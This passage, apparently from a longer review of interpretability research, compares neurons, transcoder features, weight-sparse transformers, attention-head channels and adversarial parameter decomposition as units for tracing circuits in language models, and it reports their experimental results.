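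To see whether neurons can produce a readable explanation, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier Anthropic study had used cross-layer transcoders to trace this kind of question. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the team chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as in the transcoder study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The team already knew the six groups when it chose the 23 neurons, which makes the agreement less striking.

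The interventions are stronger evidence. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model give the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions. This shows that one neuron can have a large and predictable effect, though it doesn't rule out other roles for that neuron.

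### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, some transcoder features may be copies of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such copies in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron.

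They measure a match by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, and require at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both. These thresholds are far above chance in the 2,560-dimensional stream of Gemma 3 4B, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In two dimensions, 0.7 would be a loose match, with an angle of about 45 degrees. Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums, so it doesn't have a single reading direction. When it is strongly active, however, it responds approximately to the sum or the difference of its two weight vectors, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

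About two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for much of the activity:

| Model | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (wider transcoder) | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer transcoder) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

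The second share is larger because neuron features are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. That share also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. At the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 64% of activations in a published transcoder but 13 to 25% in the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with a different method.

#### Stability across training runs

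Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If a feature reflects something real in the model, both runs should find it. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, roughly 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the rest.

Wider transcoders had many more features but not many more stable ones. Of a million features, only 22,000 had a match in the other run. About 11,500 of those were not neuron features, so transcoders find some stable structure besides neurons, but most of their other features seem to depend on chance. In one training setup, many of the non-neuron features had barely moved from their random starting directions. This was much less common in a second setup, so the cause may be the training method rather than a limitation of transcoders in general.

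#### Matching the layer's response to small changes

A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs well without responding to the inputs as the layer does. Suppose a layer computes 2*x*, and *x* and *y* happen to be equal in every training example. A transcoder that computes 2*y* or *x* + *y* would then have no error. The difference appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here it has one row, which is (2, 0) for the layer, (0, 2) for 2*y* and (1, 1) for *x* + *y*. The cosine similarity with the layer's row is 0 for 2*y* and 0.71 for *x* + *y*.

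In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features alone scored about 0.05. Other layers showed a similar pattern. The non-neuron features help to reproduce the layer's output, but they contribute almost nothing to matching how the layer responds to small changes. A similarity of 0.3 is a poor match even for the whole transcoder, which is a problem for attribution graphs that use such transcoders to explain what causes what. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not extend this comparison to larger changes, such as ablating a feature.

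Ablation did support their conclusion in one case. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching neuron features in published transcoders. When they removed those features' contributions, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Where neurons do worse

The same paper contains good reasons to keep transcoders. Keeping only the activations of the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B causes a larger squared error in the layer's output than always replacing that output with its average. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected most of the effect on the model's predictions by training one extra matrix per layer. The corrected neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but the error in the layers' outputs was still substantially higher. Neurons therefore also needed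 some training to serve as a replacement model, although RelP circuits use the original model and don't need this correction.

Neurons are also easier to interpret at high activation levels than at ordinary ones. An automated test scored neurons and transcoder features on whether all the examples that activate them have something in common. Their scores were similar when the examples came from the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further when the examples came from the whole range. For instance, Gemma 3 4B uses three polysemantic neurons in one layer to translate the Russian word for "red". The transcoder combines the activity of two to four neurons into features that respond only to "red", separating meanings that individual neurons mix.

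Neurons fail most clearly at representing particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 common phrases, the researchers found the neuron or transcoder feature that best predicted it, then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons' prediction scores averaged 0.988 out of 1. A neuron can be useful for detecting a phrase without representing that phrase in particular, so a high prediction score is weak evidence for a label.

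In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activity in the early layers and over half from about the middle onwards. This may be because early neurons are more polysemantic. A researcher tracing how a model first recognises words or short phrases may still need learned features, even if neurons would be good nodes for the later steps.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

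Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

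The nodes of their circuits are as small as the architecture allows. Each node is a neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or the point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

Individual coordinates of the stream make sense as nodes here because the zeros in the weights depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating an ordinary transformer's stream changes nothing important, but the same rotation in a sparse model could turn a weight vector like (2, 0) into (1.2, 1.6), removing the zero. The zeros also rule out many accidental connections. If a neuron writes only to coordinates 3 and 8, its virtual weight to any later neuron that reads neither is exactly zero. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the method's main advantage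 is the certainty that connections are sparse.

#### Circuit sizes

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well.

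One of the smallest has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive effect for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

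These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Unlike an attribution graph, the circuit applies to every prompt in the task, and it explains where the head attends as well as what it copies.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05. The team therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did. It also made the opposite mistake when they put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Because its nodes have hundreds of other connections, the circuit would be hard to find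 by reading the weights alone.

#### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a better model, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models or fully explain one. Even in their small models, some nodes in the more complex circuits are polysemantic.

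### Two tests of weight-sparse models

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But the search could find circuits even for a task the model had no reason to learn. When Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes gave the requested word more than 95% of the time. The natural version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

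Another experiment used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The sentences used to find the circuits always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two strategies give different answers when both names have the same gender. One complete model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of its pruned circuits were almost never right, because they used the second strategy, a shortcut that the complete model didn't rely on.

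Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros instead of averages, which usually gives smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. Layer normalisation also helps a pruned circuit perform well. With most nodes gone, the residual stream vector is shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and makes the remaining signal larger. Fixing the divisors at their original values led to much larger circuits.

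These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training itself. A commenter on the post suspects, but hasn't checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has a similar problem, because a search can select nodes whose errors happen to cancel. The risk is probably lower for the circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because they ranked neurons by individual scores instead of searching for a combination that gave the right answer. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for the same reason.

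Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, zeroing one weight changed predictions mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

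To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and that restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.009, those places recover 10%. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75%, the remaining places must recover no more than 25%, and the rule must apply to at most half of the text. The researchers also require the result to hold reliably on ten samples of new text.

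| Model | Nonzero MLP weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. It supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and it doesn't depend on any pruned circuit. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

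### What sparse models can say about ordinary ones

The main evidence that these circuits resemble those in ordinary models comes from the bracket task. Gao and colleagues designed the test from a sparse model's circuit, but long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models also rely on something like an average over the text, though they may compute it with different components, since different circuits can make the same mistake.

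To compare sparse and dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained one of each together, using "bridges" to translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. They found a coordinate in the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, which made the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", had a weaker effect.

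These experiments used a four-layer dense model and coordinates the researchers chose by hand. The bridged model is also a substitute trained to match the original, so it could compute the same outputs in a different way, as a transcoder can. For larger models, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain all of the model's behavior.

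## Components that cut across attention heads

Most of the circuits described so far have whole attention heads as nodes. This is convenient because each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. But training optimizes only the model's predictions, so a head may perform several functions or share one with other heads.

### Attention-head superposition

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites an experiment by Ahmad and colleagues (2025) in which a single head carried out several independent computations. Ahmad and colleagues could activate or suppress these computations by intervening along individual directions.

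*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that no single head computes; several heads in the same layer produce it together. The feature is active for a short stretch after the word "Which". Earlier "Which" tokens explained more than half of the variance in what the heads contributed, and over 95% when the feature was strongly active.

A layer with more tasks than heads would need to use the same head for several tasks and also spread single tasks across several heads. Researchers call this attention-head superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces the idea to Jermyn and colleagues (2023), who thought they had found it in a toy model but later decided that their example didn't quite qualify.

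*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a clearer small case, in which transformers solve several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task gets its own pair, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect, so two tasks take four heads. When the model had only three heads for two tasks, one was positive, one was negative, and the third was negative for the first task and positive for the second, so the third head's role depends on the task.

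The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of the attention units it learned spanned several heads, but that share may depend on how the researchers trained the units. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines heads that give only about 80% of their attention to the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others active often made the model worse. This suggests the heads had adapted to one another, though the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

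Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "superposition" only for layers that have more computations than heads and spread those computations across the heads. Several heads with similar roles, like the three name movers in GPT-2 small, aren't enough to show this, because they could be copies of each other.

### Splitting a head into channels

One response to a head with several jobs is to divide it into smaller nodes. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ measures its input along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. For a head's QK matrix, the sum is

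*Q*ᵀ*K* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The *u* vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the *v* vectors. Each σ is a singular value, which gives the strength of its term. If *x* is the stream at the current position and *y* is the stream at an earlier one, the attention score is

σ₁(*u*₁ · *x*)(*v*₁ · *y*) + σ₂(*u*₂ · *x*)(*v*₂ · *y*) + …

Each term works as a separate channel. It contributes only if the current position's vector has a nonzero component along its *u* and the earlier position's vector has one along its *v*. A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 channels.

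Suppose a head has two channels. The first has strength 4, with *u*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₁ = (0, 1). The second has strength 1, with *u*₂ = (0, 1) and *v*₂ = (1, 0). If *x* is (2, 1) and *y* is (1, 3), the first channel contributes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 and the second contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. To explain why the head attends to that position, researchers can look for the components that wrote along *u*₁ and *v*₁ and ignore the second channel.

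Earlier work picked one or two channels per head by hand. Franco and Crovella instead used an automatic rule to choose the channels that matter on each input, and traced the Mary-and-John circuit through all the heads and layers of GPT-2 small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines their method. The new version starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, finds which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did, and repeats this for the components it has found until no more remain.

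Singular value decomposition is a general mathematical procedure, so it isn't obvious why its directions should match a model's features. Franco and colleagues tested this in a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The team then added a head that had to attend whenever one feature was present at the current position and another at the earlier one. After training, the head had a single large singular value, with *u* along the first feature and *v* along the second. Both features had also moved to right angles with all the others, leaving 18 features to share eight dimensions. In a larger model with 20 such pairs, the channels still matched the features, and their strengths reflected how much each pair was supposed to affect attention.

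Franco and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair of features, training gives the head a rank-one QK matrix. Its two directions are the two features after a correction for how the features overlap. If the features are spread evenly over the space, the directions match them exactly.

Nobody can observe the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia, so the team tested an indirect prediction in these models. If channels match features, a few channels should account for most of each attention score. The team found evidence of this, which supports using channels to trace what a head responds to but doesn't show that any particular channel has a clear meaning.

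Channels have two other limitations as nodes. The directions of a head's channels must be at right angles to each other, so the head can't have separate channels for features whose directions overlap, as they do in superposition. Each channel also belongs to one head, so channels can't represent a job that several heads share.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

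*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each rank-one piece is a parameter subcomponent, which reads along its *V* and writes along its *U*. These directions don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. Models usually store the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a single piece can extend across every head.

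There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four demands:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. Including Δ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
- As few pieces as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Ablating the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the model's output.
- Each piece is simple.

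#### A split that fails

Take the three unit vectors from the earlier example of cars, dogs and boats, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, which are 120 degrees apart in a plane. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is

*I* = ⅔(*u*₁*u*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*u*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*u*₃ᵀ)

This decomposition has one piece for each feature, but all three pieces are necessary on the input *u*₁. The first piece writes ⅔*u*₁. The dot product of *u*₁ with each of the other vectors is −½, so the other pieces write −⅓*u*₂ and −⅓*u*₃, which add up to ⅓*u*₁. Dropping them leaves only two thirds of the correct output. The split therefore fails the third demand if we claim that only the first piece is necessary on this input.

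Removing the factor of ⅔ would make the first piece sufficient on its own, but the three pieces would sum to 1.5 times the identity, which would violate the first requirement.

The example also shows why the third demand covers every combination. Suppose the next layer uses only the direction of its input. Removing both of the other pieces then does no harm, because ⅔*u*₁ points in the right direction. But removing only the second piece leaves *u*₁ + ⅓*u*₂, which points about 19 degrees away from *u*₁, and a test that always removed both pieces would miss this problem.

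#### A split that works

The same three directions can give a valid split if a nonlinear function follows. Suppose a matrix has rows *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, each row feeds a ReLU neuron, and each row is one piece. As with the car in the earlier example, the input *u*₁ activates only the first neuron, because the other two sums are negative. Removing some or all of the second or third piece only brings a negative sum closer to zero, so the output stays the same.

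These pieces meet the first three demands, with one piece necessary for each feature. Singular value decomposition could give only two pieces, because the input has two dimensions. To judge whether a split is acceptable, we need to know both the matrix and what the network does with its output.

#### How training enforces the demands

A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts how necessary each piece is at each token position. This prediction, called the causal importance, is a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a number between its causal importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, one with an importance of 0.3 may shrink to as little as 30% of its size, and one with an importance of 0 may disappear. One part of the loss measures how much these changes alter the model's predictions, and another penalises high importances.

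Having rank one doesn't guarantee that a piece is simple, since one piece can serve two unrelated jobs that never occur together. Splitting it in two wouldn't lower the total importance, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty on pieces that are necessary often. If a piece is fully necessary *s* times in a batch of text, its penalty is proportional to

*s* log₂(1 + *s*)

This is 8 × log₂9, or about 25.4, for one piece that is necessary eight times, and 2 × 4 × log₂5, or about 18.6, for two pieces that are each necessary four times. Training therefore favours the two specialised pieces.

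### From attributions to adversarial ablations

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) introduced the idea of dividing a network's weights into parts that add up to the whole and are each needed on few inputs. Each part was a full set of weights for the network, so 1,000 parts would take up as much memory as 1,000 copies of the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used less memory by making each part a rank-one piece of a single matrix. It also introduced random partial ablations to test whether the pieces deemed unnecessary really were. Researchers used it mainly on toy models, where they could check the answer, and on a single layer of GPT-2 small.

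Random ablations can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 pieces of an input are considered unnecessary, but half of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other half each subtract 0.1. Their effects cancel when all of them are present. Removing each piece with a probability of one half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, but removing only the negative ones raises it by 5.

Adversarial parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore includes an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ablations. The pieces and their importances have to withstand these ablations as well as random ones. This version also adds the frequency penalty.

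However, an adversary can be too strict. In the example, the 100 small effects might be harmless interference from circuits the network isn't using. A strong enough adversary could add up this interference in one direction and make every unused circuit look necessary. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same ablations on every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the accidental noise in each one. They don't have a principled way to decide how much robustness a decomposition needs.

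### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding or the final matrix. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces. An average token position needed 205 pieces, or between eight and nine per matrix.

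To measure what the decomposition loses, the team compared the altered model's loss with the loss of the original at earlier stages of its own training:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial ablations | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
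| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model keeps only the pieces that the method marks as at all necessary, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Random ablations give a lower loss because they leave many of the supposedly unnecessary pieces partly in place, so some of those pieces must be useful. For comparison, the team cites a figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. A similar figure for a decomposition of nearly every layer is a good result, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is only rough.

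In an automated test, the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, once the team ignored importances below 0.1. Some still have several meanings. For example, one piece in the first MLP layer is necessary on female names, text about women, and some scientific passages.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with sparse reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose. The parameter pieces raised the loss less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether the team measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or total active parameters.

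The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the team had trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final predictions but the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the pieces' advantage disappeared. The best transcoders then did better than the pieces, but only under the conditions the transcoders were trained in.

These conditions differ in what each transcoder reads. It can read the original model's stream, or a stream that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for ordinary transcoders and for the parameter pieces:

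| Replacement | Under its training conditions | Under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on the original stream |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four in place |
| Parameter pieces | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

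A transcoder that reproduced its layer's computation should do well under all of these conditions. The large failures suggest that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. The parameter pieces are less able to do this because they are parts of the original matrices and were trained under many different ablations. The choice between the two methods depends on whether researchers want the best predictions in one setting or components that behave consistently across several.

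The methods also respond differently to extra capacity. The number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. Among features of a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, which suggests that the larger one had split them. The parameter decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (counted somewhat differently from above), even when the team varied the number available from half to four times the usual. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest.

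The third demand explains this difference. Suppose a decomposition had a separate piece for each training text that reproduced the model's output on that text alone. It would look perfect if researchers kept only the matching piece each time. But leaving in some of the other pieces would disrupt the output, so training with random and adversarial ablations rules out such a decomposition.

### One behaviour across several heads

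In the second attention layer of this model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this shared behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix. Earlier researchers would instead have called the first head the previous-token head and made it a node.

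To see how one pair of pieces can affect several heads, suppose the query piece reads along *V*_q and the key piece reads along *V*_k. Both reading directions are the same for every head, but each piece's writing vector has a separate section for each head. If *U*_qʰ and *U*_kʰ are the sections for head *h*, the pair adds

(*V*_q · *x*)(*V*_k · *y*)(*U*_qʰ · *U*_kʰ)

to that head's attention score. If the first two factors are 2 and 1, and the third is 3 in one head, 1 in another and 0 in a third, the pair adds 6, 2 and 0 to their scores. The model also rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the last factor can be large for nearby tokens and small for distant ones.

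The two pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues identified are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They interact most strongly at short distances, in several heads at once. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating the other query pieces did not noticeably change the average attention pattern.

The ablation alone doesn't show that this pair is responsible, because the same query piece also works with other key pieces. One of these is necessary mainly on punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. Together with the query piece, it directs several heads to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. The team therefore also removed only the first pair's contribution to the scores. Attention to recent tokens again disappeared across the heads that had it, which is good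 evidence that the pair causes the behaviour in all of them.

The heads may each carry different information from the recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read, after weighting them by how much the activations vary in each direction. The subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, which the team describes as weak evidence. Each head in this model can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so sharing the behaviour across heads would let the layer carry forward more information from the previous token.

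Some behaviours involve fewer heads. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it", mostly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The query piece is also strongly active on the verb in "she is", but it usually isn't needed there because neither key piece responds to "she". The detector is crude enough that a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

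### A circuit for "The princess lost her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and recalculated their importances for this single prediction, again with random and adversarial ablations. This left 150 nodes, each a piece at a particular token position. They then drew edges using gradients, which measure how strongly one piece influenced another but don't give the function that connects them.

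The two strongest paths have plausible interpretations:

1. At "princess", pieces in the first MLP layer detect that the word is female. The last attention layer carries this to "lost" through its general previous-token behaviour. Ablating the piece that writes it there changes the model's top prediction to "his".
2. At "lost", pieces in the first and third MLP layers detect a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

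For "The prince lost", the same procedure gave a circuit with 160 nodes. Of the 150 nodes in the first circuit, 95 also appeared in the second at the same positions, including those on the path from the verb but not those that carry the female signal.

When the team searched without random or adversarial ablations, they found a circuit for "her" with only six nodes, which correspond closely to these two paths. It looks like a much better explanation than the larger one until the adversary chooses which of the other pieces to leave in:

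| Circuit for "her" | Everything outside removed | Random ablations outside | Adversarial ablations outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 nodes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six nodes promote "her" and give it a higher probability than the full model does, but they leave out the components that would promote other words and those that counteract them. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same problem, since most methods test a circuit by removing everything else at once. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which pruned circuits outperformed their models. But an adversary can also create combinations that never occur in normal use, so failing the adversarial test doesn't prove that the model relies on all of the missing components. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since adversarial ablations still lower its probability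 from 1.000 to 0.443. The team interpreted only a small part of it.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has a known role, changing its weights should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every text emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Making "o" more likely after every colon would have disrupted ordinary text, so they found a piece in the third MLP layer that is necessary on the first character of emoticons and rarely elsewhere.

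They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing vector with −α times the direction that raises the logit of "o". The minus sign is needed because this piece has negative activations on emoticons. For example, with α set to 3 and an activation of −2, the edited piece adds 6 times the "o" direction.

The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. The team compared it with LoRA adapters, which are small trained changes to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. Manual editing may therefore be most useful when there is little training data or when people need to understand the change. The team says it chose this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result doesn't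 show how well the method would work on less isolated behaviours.

### Scale, cost and remaining errors

The experiment used only one small model, with a third as many layers as GPT-2 small and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. The decomposition also needs a second network to predict the importances. Based on its published dimensions, that network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the model. Each step used one-sixteenth as much text but also involved several rounds of adversarial search. To reduce the computation needed for larger models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing them only on a narrow set of inputs.

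Accuracy under adversarial ablation is a more basic problem. The team measured how far the predictions diverged from the original model's as they gave the adversary more steps to find damaging ablations:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore still have a very large effect on the output. Part of this effect may be harmless interference that the adversary has added up, but Bushnaq and colleagues believe a better decomposition could be much more robust.

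Repeating the training with a different random seed also changes the pieces. The average cosine similarity between each piece's writing direction and the closest one from another run was 0.48, and for reading directions it was 0.52. The average was 0.81 for ordinary transcoder features and 0.44 for features from transcoders trained on the model's final predictions.

A rank-one piece covers only part of one matrix, while many computations involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that are often necessary together, but their method compares pieces only at the same token position. The method could easily fail to group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which act at different positions.

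## Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though each task had exactly one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the phrase "the IOI circuit" as an example (IOI stands for indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task). But researchers have divided networks into heads, neurons, learned features, channels and pieces of weight matrices, and each division gives different circuits. Calling one of them "the circuit" assumes three things:

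1. On a given input, a behaviour comes from a limited part of the network.
2. One division of the network into parts is better than its rivals, by standards that don't depend on the analyst.
3. Current methods can find that division.

One can accept one of these and reject the next. For example, a network might use only a few of its parts on each input even if there were several equally good ways to divide it into parts.

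### Does a behaviour come from a limited part of the network?

Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or at least uses them to different degrees, because otherwise nobody could divide it into parts with separate functions. They also note that weights have no effect for a given input if they follow a ReLU neuron that outputs zero, or if they read a direction at right angles to the current activations.

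This makes it plausible that much of a network is idle at any moment, but not that the rest divides neatly by function. Better evidence would be a double dissociation, where ablating one part impairs task A but not task B, and ablating another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports such effects in recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) trained on many tasks. The separation appeared in subspaces of the activations but not in single neurons. A network can therefore look less modular than it is because researchers chose the wrong parts. This also makes the assumption of modularity hard to refute, since its defenders can always attribute a failure to find modules to the choice of parts.

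For language models, the evidence is mixed. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an average token needed about 205 of 10,000 pieces. But when limited to the necessary pieces, the model performed only as well as it had 12% of the way through its training. Either the rest of the model's ability is spread widely across the weights, or the method divides the weights badly.

### Six standards for a component

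Researchers judge components by at least six standards:

- The architecture marks the component off, as it does a neuron or an attention head.
- People can understand what the component does.
- Few components are active on any one input.
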